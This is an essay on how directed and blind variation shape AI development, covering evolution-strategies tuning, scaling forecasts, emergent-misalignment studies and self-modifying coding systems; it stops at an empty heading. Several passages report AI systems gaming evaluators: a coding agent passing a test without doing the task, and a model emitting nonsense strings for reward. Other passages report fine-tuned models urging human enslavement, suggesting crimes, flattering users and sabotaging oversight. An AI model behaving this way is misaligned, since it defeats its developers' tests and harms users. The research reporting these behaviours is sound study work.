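The environment then shifts permanently, and in the main example *p* rises from 0.40 to 0.60. One member in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right behaviour for the new conditions, with *f* at 0.60. The rest belong to a lineage whose *f* is still 0.40. This second lineage now loses 0.081 per generation, so it grows about 8 per cent less each generation than the first. Lo and Zhao call this initial difference in growth Δ.

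They compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The population improves only as the correct lineage outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the mistaken lineage also closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap in each generation and passes on the result. This is the same rule as the simple form of guided variation, and λ is 0.10 in the example.
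- In agent-directed evolution, the mistaken lineage first generates *n* variants of itself. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ, which is 0.5 in the example. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the right behaviour, and that variant then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

Selection between the two lineages continues in all three. The table gives the long-run rate at which the population's loss shrinks, followed by the average number of generations until the loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value. *G*, which measures how much search adds, is the average of −log(1 − ρ*U*), where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. Each rate contains a factor of 2 because the loss depends on the square of the distance.

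| Type of evolution | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The first two rates are close, and correspond to halving the loss about every 4.3 and 3.3 generations. Darwinian evolution takes 145 generations instead of 22 mainly because the correct lineage starts out so rare that it must grow for over a hundred generations before it has much effect on the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. By their formulas, each tenfold reduction in the correct lineage's starting share adds about 28 generations to the Darwinian time but hardly changes the Lamarckian time. If half the population had the right behaviour from the start, selection alone would take about 40 generations and inherited learning about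 20. The advantage of inherited learning is therefore greatest when almost nobody has a good solution yet.

Learning also has to be fast enough. The Lamarckian rate exceeds the Darwinian one only if λ is greater than 1 − *e*^(−Δ), or about 0.078 in this example. When learning closes 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, the population takes 223 generations to reach the 1 per cent mark, longer than with no learning. The mistaken lineage slowly improves, so the correct lineage loses its advantage before it has time to spread. The population still loses less growth overall than it would without learning, because most of its members start improving immediately.

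The fall from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from an additional step in the right direction, which closes a quarter of the gap on average. In that case the agent generates only one variant per generation, so the evaluator has nothing to compare and always keeps it. Choosing among variants has a smaller effect. With ten variants per generation the time falls to 3.9 generations, and with twenty it falls to about 3.7. If no variant can close more than half the gap, extra variants only make it more likely that one comes close to that limit.

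Lo and Zhao also let the agent decide how many variants to generate. If only speed matters, the agent should generate as many as it can. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources that a generation's learning does, generating five uses the fewest resources overall in the example. The best number rises to nine if a variant can close the whole gap and falls to three if a variant can close at most a fifth of it. If variants can close at most half a per cent of the gap, the agent does best not to search. An agent that tries to save resources may therefore search less on harder problems.

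### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator is mistaken. Search and learning now move the agent's lineage towards the evaluator's target, while the environment still favours the true optimum.

Suppose that the true optimum is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. The agent's loss against the evaluator's target shrinks as fast as before, halving in about 0.84 generations on average, and generating more variants makes it shrink faster. But the lineage ends up at 0.55, so its true loss per generation falls from 0.081 to about 0.005 and further search doesn't reduce it. Lo and Zhao connect this to AI agents that satisfy a test without doing what it was meant to measure, as one agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding system.

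The population can still recover, because the small correct lineage keeps its behaviour at 0.60 and grows slightly faster. In the long run, the population's true loss shrinks at a rate of 2*R*, where *R* is the loss that remains at the wrong target. With these numbers, the true loss halves about every 68 generations, but only once the correct lineage is common. If that lineage starts at one in 10,000, its advantage is so small that it needs roughly 1,800 generations on average to make up half the population.

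Still, the mistaken evaluator in this example removes about 94 per cent of the original loss, most of it within a few generations. Selection alone would need about 130 generations to remove as much. A slightly wrong evaluator may be better than none if the remaining error does little harm. But the formula measures only lost growth, and in a real AI system a small departure from the intended behaviour could do great harm.

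Selection corrects larger errors more easily. With a target of 0.45, the remaining loss is about nine times as large, but in the long run it halves about every 8 generations because the correct lineage has a much bigger advantage. Small mistakes in an evaluator can therefore persist much longer than large ones.

### What the ranking depends on

Lo and Zhao assume strongly directed variation. In their model, every variant moves towards the target, and only the distance is uncertain. They do not explain how an agent achieves this. With one variant per generation, the long-run rate in the example falls from 0.82 to 0.52 if half the variants go the wrong way and the evaluator rejects them. If only one variant in twenty goes the right way, the rate is 0.24, barely above the 0.21 for learning alone. An agent could compensate by producing many more variants, but then it would depend heavily on the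 evaluator to find the good ones.

Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation. Their Darwinian population can only spread behaviour that some members already have, so it never adapts if nobody starts with the right behaviour. Real populations keep producing new variants, as Luria and Delbrück's bacteria did. With mutation, the population could adapt, but the delay might remain, because a new mutant in a large population may start far rarer than one in 10,000. A fair comparison would give all three kinds of evolution the same supply of mutations.

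An external evaluator identifies the variant closest to the right behaviour, so the agent does not need to know what that behaviour is. Such an evaluator is realistic in some fields. Lo and Zhao discuss OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI, the agents took about 88 hours to produce it and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. No comparable program can check whether an assistant gives good advice. Lo and Zhao also keep the evaluator's target the same in every generation, so they do not cover an agent that learns to influence its evaluator.

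Recovery from a wrong target also requires that a correct lineage already exist and keep its behaviour while the other lineage follows the evaluator. If every developer trained towards the same flawed benchmark, selection might have no better lineage to favour, and the error would remain. In the model, selection also favours exactly the behaviour that people intended, but AI systems spread partly because users choose them, and users may prefer something else. If users prefer flattering assistants, selection on real outcomes will favour flattery even when the evaluator correctly penalises it.

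Lo and Zhao use the example's values of λ and ρ only as illustrations, and nobody has shown that they match a real line of AI systems. They also measure speed mainly in generations, which can differ in length. Extra search need not lengthen a generation if an agent can test its variants side by side, but each variant adds time if the agent has to test them one after another. If a Darwinian generation took a day and an agent-directed one took a month, the Darwinian population would reach the 1 per cent mark first, even though it needs 145 generations and the agent-directed population needs 6.2.

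## How far AI developers can aim their changes and predict the results

Lo and Zhao assumed that every variant an agent generates moves towards its target. This is nearly true of some parts of AI development but far from true of others, because developers change models at several levels and can calculate much more about some levels than others.

### What each level of training aims at

A language model first learns by predicting text. For each position in a document, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and if *p* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69.

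Gradient descent works out how the average loss, *L*, would change if each weight, *w*, rose slightly, then adjusts the weight accordingly:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The step size, *η*, is a small number that the developers choose. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together, using a few times the computation needed to run the model once. By Sober's definition this is about as directed as change can be, but the target is only the loss on the current batch of text. The calculation ignores whether the model is honest, cheap to run or popular. The slopes also describe only how the loss changes near the current weights, so gradient descent can aim the next small step without predicting the finished model.

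In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a problem and an evaluator scores them. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each score with the average for all the answers. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers are 1.73 standard deviations above the average and the wrong ones are 0.58 below it. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these distances from the average.

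The model draws its answers from what it already tends to produce, so they are only as good as its earlier training. The update to the weights, by contrast, is aimed at a higher score. It relies on comparing the answers' scores, so it has no direction if they are all the same. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 30 answers would contain a success only about 3 per cent of the time.

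A model can also score higher without behaving as its developers want. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for concise answers by comparing each answer's length with that of a short correct one. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well. The researchers could prevent this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but only if the penalty was large enough.

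The size of that penalty is part of the training recipe, along with the step size, the choice of data and the architecture. Developers usually can't calculate how a small change in the recipe would affect the finished model, so they try different settings. Qiu and colleagues tested a small grid of penalties and step sizes for every model they trained with reinforcement learning, because the training made little progress when these values were badly chosen. To save money, developers also try recipes on small models first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research on whether developers can use small models to rank collections of training text before paying for a large run. The small model serves the same purpose as the wind tunnel, and its results can mislead in the same way if the large model responds differently.

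### What a direction is worth

A simple calculation shows how much gradient descent gains from knowing the direction. Tejedor (2018), in *A dimensional acceleration of gradient descent-like methods, using persistent random walkers*, worked out how well a random downhill step lines up with the steepest way down. An alignment of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With *d* weights, where *d* is large, the average alignment is about

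√(2 / (π*d*)).

With two weights this is about 0.64, with a million it is 0.0008, and with 7 billion it is about 0.00001. Random steps become so inefficient because a large network has an enormous number of directions that barely affect the loss.

If the slope stayed constant, a network with a million weights would need about 1,250 random downhill steps to make as much progress as one step of the same length in the best direction. Half of all random steps go uphill, so a developer who tested each step before taking it would need about 2,500 tests. Backpropagation finds the best direction with only as much computation as a few tests.

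Directed change is worthwhile only if finding the direction takes no more work than it saves. Without backpropagation, a developer would have to move each weight up and down separately to measure its slope, which takes two million tests for a single step. Random steps, which Tejedor proposed for cases like this, then make progress about 800 times as fast per test as directed ones.

### Tuning a model with random changes

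These figures suggest that nobody could tune a language model with billions of weights by changing them at random. Qiu and colleagues did so with evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s. Their version repeats four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Score the copies on the same problems.
3. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, as in GRPO.
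4. Move the original model by the average of the 30 random changes, with each change multiplied by its copy's standardised score.

A copy that did worse than average has a negative score, so the model moves away from that copy's changes. The next round starts from the updated model and doesn't reuse the copies.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and gave each the same number of attempts at training problems. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by each of three of the seven models.

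| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The smallest model almost never solved a puzzle, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to strengthen. Random changes to the weights could still produce copies that did slightly better. But Countdown is a narrow task with an exact answer, and these models are small by current standards, so the table doesn't show that evolution strategies would outperform reinforcement learning on other tasks or with larger models.

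Part of the explanation is that alignment doesn't measure the length of the step. If a model has *d* weights, the length of a random change to all of them grows in proportion to √*d*, while its alignment with any useful direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) proves that these effects cancel. For a given slope, a random change moves a model just as far in the useful direction whether the model has a million weights or 7 billion, so the copies still differ measurably in score. The proof assumes that the score changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, which holds only for small changes.

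Averaging explains the rest. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each random change into a part along the best direction and a part at right angles to it. When they weight the changes by score, the first parts add up and the others partly cancel. In the simplest version of their model, an update based on *N* copies moves the weights a distance *α* in the best direction and a distance

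*α*√((*d* − 1) / *N*)

sideways. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways distance is about 15,000 times the useful one. The update's alignment is therefore about 0.00007, roughly seven times better than a random downhill step but still extremely poor. The method works because language models can absorb a great deal of sideways movement without getting worse. Once there are enough copies to keep that movement fairly harmless, more copies add little. In a test on Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-weight model, the gain per update levelled off at around 30 copies.

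Dailey and colleagues also found that late in training, all 30 copies were often worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original scores 80 and the copies score between 70 and 74. The random changes are all nearly the same length, so each copy loses about the same amount from moving so far. The copies that score 74 do better than the others because their changes point partly in a good direction, and a much shorter step in that direction can improve the original. To check this, the researchers scored 300 random directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well at long distances usually did so at short ones too.

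Smaller changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training went more slowly because noise in the scores hid the differences between copies. Dailey and colleagues explained why an intermediate size of change works best and derived a formula for it. The formula depends on how noisy the scores are and how sharply performance falls away from the original model. Developers don't know either of these in advance, so the researchers still had to compare several sizes.

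The random changes in this method are blind, because the computer generates them before it has any scores. The successive versions of the model still move steadily towards a higher score, so an analyst who counts updates rather than copies will find directed change. The method differs somewhat from ordinary selection, because late in training no copies beat the parent, and a rule of keeping only those that did would have left nothing to keep. The model also improved when the researchers applied only a shrunken version of the best of the 30 changes, but less than with the weighted average.

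The success of blind search also seems to depend on earlier training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often random changes improve a model, and found that the share rises with size in models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They then generated thousands of random versions of a model and had the best 50 vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation, although some of the gain came from better formatting. In a smaller experiment with networks that predict how a curve continues, random changes produced good predictions in a network already trained on several kinds of curve, but not in an untrained one. Gradient descent had apparently moved the weights to a region where blind changes could succeed, which fits Campbell's view that past selection improves later trials.

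One possible reason is that tuning a trained model is a simpler problem than its number of weights suggests. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that developers can tune such models about as well by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers. However, evolution strategies may also work without earlier training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) used very large populations to train a language model from scratch with only whole-number arithmetic. It also proved that, for small enough random changes, the average update approaches the one that gradient descent would make, so evolution strategies with enough copies estimate the same direction.

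### Forecasts of loss and of ability

A developer can aim a change well without being able to predict where a long series of such changes will lead. The best evidence that developers have this kind of foresight comes from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computation, data or weights. A common form is

*L* = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is the amount of computation, *c* is a floor that the loss approaches, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to earlier runs. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor.

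OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, according to its technical report on the model (2023). The forecast required only the assumption that the trend in smaller runs would continue, not a theory of why loss follows that trend. OpenAI also forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

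Later research found that this difficulty is common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance showed no trend, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or got worse with scale at some point. Seemingly minor choices also affected the results. Measuring loss on a different collection of text could reverse which training data looked better, and performance on one set of common-sense questions improved smoothly with scale in one study but not in another.

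The 39 per cent refers to tasks that fit one simple family of curves, so other methods may be able to predict some of the rest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to forecast accuracy from the records of many training runs. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve. It also worked on kinds of model and task missing from its training data. But it uses accuracy scores from earlier checkpoints, so it is more useful for predicting how a run will continue than for deciding whether to start one. A low average error can also hide a large error on an important task.

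Developers can also try to predict a model's abilities from its loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, tend to have the same abilities. The match isn't exact. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a study in which models with almost identical loss performed very differently on tasks. Even an exact match would help mainly with models that resemble existing ones. A company that trains a model to a lower loss than anyone has reached may know the loss in advance, but it has no earlier model with that loss to test.

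### A design that worked for unknown reasons

Scaling laws predict what happens when developers scale up an existing design, but the effect of a new design is harder to predict. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer changed part of the standard architecture for language models so that one set of internal values multiplies another and acts as a gate. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, one gated version averaged 73.95, compared with 72.76 for a standard one. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of such designs and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

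Shazeer's remark was a joke, and he had some reason to try gates because they had already helped in older kinds of neural network. Once the gated design had helped, other developers could expect it to help their own models too. The participants in Derex's wheel experiment also improved their wheels without understanding them better. The lack of an explanation matters more when developers change something else, because they can't tell whether the gates will still help.

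### Narrow training with broad effects

In that case, developers at least got the improvement they had tested for. Jan Betley and colleagues describe a much less welcome surprise in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming.

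On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the broad change, which appeared when the training answers harmed users who had not asked for flawed code.

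Betley and his coauthors discovered emergent misalignment by accident. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Betley had trained a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment and happened to ask it about its alignment. Edward Turner and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The survey is good evidence that the field did not foresee the effect, though it doesn't prove that the effect was unpredictable.

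Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it wasn't limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice, which developers are more likely to overlook, made the model slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did.

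The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when an evaluator rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on a representation of bad character that the model already has.

Other developers' models behave similarly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that more than 95 per cent of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but a substantial share were not aligned after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. After training on the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, but also to some about everyday relationships and its worldview.

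Narrow training doesn't always have this effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The rates in these studies aren't strictly comparable, because researchers used different questions and definitions of misalignment.

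The figures for random steps help explain the side effect. If only a few directions in a model's weights affect its safety, a random change will almost always miss them, just as it almost always misses the best way to lower the loss. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes this argument formally, then reports that real fine-tuning systematically contradicts this prediction. Gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. *Where is the Mind?* uses this to explain emergent misalignment, arguing that moving the whole model towards an "evil" persona fits the insecure code more efficiently than learning a separate habit for programming. If so, the broad change happened because training was well aimed at its narrow target. Evolution strategies might well do the same with the same data, because their average update also moves the weights in a direction that improves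 the score.

### Predicting side effects in advance

Since 2025, researchers have tried to detect such changes before they show up in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. It also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the researchers' tests found any misaligned answers.

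The researchers had identified this feature by studying models that were already misaligned. Later studies looked for warning signs sooner. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to personality traits were present in OLMo 3's internal activity after only 0.22 per cent of its first stage of training, and could still steer the finished model. For *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified the directions behind emergent misalignment before producing any misaligned model, and used random directions as a control. This is better evidence that the persona helps to cause the effect, because training on bad advice can't have created the persona.

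*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real forecast. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. A developer could in principle make this prediction before doing the fine-tuning. The alignment scores of the model's earlier answers were less useful, showing only tentative signs of a correlation with scores after fine-tuning.

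Developers can also change the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributes to a behaviour, to adjust how misaligned the model becomes. Adding ordinary conversation, as in *Activation Oracles*, is a cruder method that doesn't require finding the harmful examples. Misalignment may also be easy to undo once it has appeared. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

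These methods would probably have caught the problem Betley found, but only because researchers now know what to look for. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* covers four traits, and the method Wang and colleagues used starts with a set of questions that bring out the unwanted behaviour. Before 2025, few developers would have had a reason to check whether programming exercises changed a model's views on humanity. Checking every model for a long list of traits would help, but it wouldn't reveal a trait missing from the list.

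### Loss, ability and character

Suppose an engineer is about to fine-tune a model on a million conversations about car repair. She can be nearly certain that the loss on those conversations will fall, because the training procedure calculates how to lower it at every step. She is less certain how many more cars the model will diagnose correctly, but she can get a useful estimate from smaller runs, especially if ability at this task has improved smoothly in the past. She may have no estimate of how the model will respond to a lonely user or a request for financial advice.

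The developer's uncertainty grows partly because each prediction covers more situations than the last. The loss is a single number that she can compute at any time. Ability at car repair is broader, but she can write a reasonably representative test of it. A model's character includes its behaviour in conversations she hasn't thought of, and emergent misalignment shows that training in one subject can alter behaviour in an unrelated one. OpenAI had a milder surprise of this kind in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

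Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that engineers can predict some effects of a change before trying it, but accurate predictions about loss are weak evidence of foresight in general. The engineer's change is strongly directed towards lower loss and probably towards better repair advice, but it may be blind with respect to the model's character. It could even be worse than blind if some of the repair advice is subtly wrong and training steadily moves the model towards a character she would reject. Until she can predict character better, she has to produce the model and then test it to find out whether she wants to keep it.

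## What happens when AI systems propose the changes

An engineer who has to test every change anyway can ask a language model to suggest some of them. Several research groups have automated this process, and some record the suggestions that failed as well as those that worked. These records make it possible to compare an AI system's suggestions with chance, which is rarely possible with published histories of AI models.

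### A shared loop

Google DeepMind built an early system of this kind, called FunSearch. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its work in 2023 was the first to show that language models can write functions in computer code that help to discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. AlphaEvolve is DeepMind's more general successor from 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which another group published that year, applies a similar method to coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. All three systems repeat the same steps:

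1. Keep an archive of programs and their scores.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, usually favouring programs that did well.
3. Have a language model write a modified version of the parent.
4. Run the new version and score it.
5. Add it to the archive or discard it.

The system picks a parent partly at random, and the language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated. But the system also gives the model the parent's code and a prompt to improve it, so the model's change is an attempt to raise the score. Researchers have to measure whether such attempts do better than chance.

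People usually decide how to score the programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, says that the language model introduces variation and the user typically supplies the evaluator, which it calls the "fitness function".

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares two DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve changes whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier solutions, and it gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include scores, program outputs and relevant papers, and its results improve with stronger models. This is a first sign that its suggestions are directed, because random edits would not improve with more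 information or a stronger model. However, the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the whole drop in suggestions to the model.

### Results from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. A search program that AlphaEvolve developed through 15 successive changes found the method. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some gains were small. For example, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

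The system also improved Google's own computing. One rule it wrote assigns jobs to machines and recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise go to waste. Another rule divides up large multiplications during the training of Gemini, Google's language model. These multiplications ran 23 per cent faster on average than under the rule Google's experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

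These comparisons with earlier human work show that the results are useful, but not which part of the loop produced them. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing one part at a time, which is called an ablation. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time and couldn't build on earlier successes. In another, it received no background on the problem, and in a third, the system used only a small model. Averaged over three runs, each version did clearly worse than the full system with the same amount of computation, so inheritance and informed suggestions both helped. The researchers did not replace the model with a source of random edits, so the ablations do not show how much its suggestions improve on blind change.

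### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected success. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice, so their system replaces this perfect foresight with trial and error, testing each change it makes.

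The system starts with one simple coding agent. At each step, a parent agent examines records of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The language model inside the agent stays the same throughout. The system archives every descendant that can still edit code, however low its score, but agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. An agent that already has many working offspring is less likely to be picked, which makes the system more likely to build on lines it has explored less.

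Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 steps on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains bugs and other problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
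| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version comes close to directed change without selection. The agent still studied its failures and tried to fix them, but the system kept each new version of the agent, better or worse, as long as it could still edit code. Scores hardly rose. The agent's suggestions were not reliable enough to improve its performance without a way to return to better earlier versions.

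Too much selection also held the system back. When it always used the best agent so far as the parent, it missed improvements that started from weaker agents. On SWE-bench, two of the final winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Drexler credited engineers with the ability to accept a change that does harm on its own because they know what will follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets some of the same benefit without planning ahead, by giving weaker versions a chance to produce offspring.

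Improving the agent that makes the changes also mattered. When the starting agent made all the changes, final scores were about 10 points lower than in the full system, and 32.5 per cent of descendants on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent. Even in the full system, nearly half of the changes left the new agent unable to edit code. That failure rate would be high for an aircraft engineer, but random changes to a program's text would probably break the program even more often.

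The scores may partly reflect luck, because a system that picks the highest of many scores will tend to pick lucky ones. The 38 per cent on Polyglot comes from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark the same agent scored 30.7 per cent, while the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent, almost the same as on the 50 tasks. The improvement is real but about a third smaller than in the table, and the gaps between the versions may be inflated as well. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so repeating it is slow. Zhang and colleagues report three runs of the full system on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

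They also checked whether the improvements depended on the model inside the agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent had a much smaller advantage with the same model, scoring 36.8 per cent against the starting agent's 35.6. Some inherited improvements therefore help many models, while others mostly make up for one model's weaknesses.

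### Comparing proposals with chance

The clearest test of whether a model's changes are directed towards a higher score looks at its suggestions before any selection has taken place.

*Prior or Feedback?* (2026) reports a test in which a language model chose settings for adapting neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of equations in physics. Its median first suggestion, made before it had seen any results, was better than 91.7 per cent of 60 random settings. Only two of its 36 first suggestions were worse than the typical random one. A random search would need about 12 attempts on average to find a setting as good as the median first suggestion. With 20 attempts each, the model beat random search in all 36 comparisons, and in 35 of 36 it beat a standard method that learns from its earlier attempts.

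*EvoMO-SR* (2026) tests the effect of directed variation in an evolutionary search for formulas that fit a set of data. A language model normally rewrites the formulas. For the test, the researchers replaced it with a traditional operator that swaps a randomly chosen part of a formula for a random new part. Selection worked as before, but the resulting formulas fit the data less accurately. The comparison covers only two datasets with five runs each, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

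A model that beats chance on its first attempt must be using something it learned earlier. Campbell would have traced that knowledge to the people who wrote its training text, because they had already tried many settings and formulas and written about the ones that worked.

Models also propose better changes when they can see what earlier changes did. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) points out that an ordinary system rebuilds its prompt at every step and keeps nothing in between. Giving the model records of how earlier changes to each part of a program had worked out made the search faster and more consistent, and it found better programs. In the same way, an engineer might reject a wing because she remembers a similar one that failed.

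Other evidence shows that AI systems have a limited ability to aim their changes at improvements. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four evolutionary systems, with more than 10,000 different programs. Each run had 100 steps, but the best program typically descended from the starting program through only four to six changes. Most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

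The models also kept restoring code they had removed. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines a model added were identical to lines previously deleted in the same lineage, usually about five steps earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this may be sensible, since good programmers also restore code after a failed experiment, but a programmer who remembered the experiment would have less and less reason to repeat it.

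Pelleriti and colleagues then sorted the changes into nine types. The models most often adjusted numbers in the program, such as the size of a step. Changes to a program's overall structure or efficiency were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Adding an outside software library looked most useful, but the automatic labelling was unreliable for that type. The models thus tend to make certain types of change, and these tendencies are only loosely related to what raises the score. Claidière and colleagues would call this a form of attraction, in which changes tend towards what comes naturally to whoever makes them.

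The exact program a model writes is largely a matter of chance. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the prompt from each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs achieved a median of 76 per cent of the original's score. A single suggestion can therefore look like a lucky mutation even when the prompt made the model likely to produce something fairly good.

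### Better proposals or more selection

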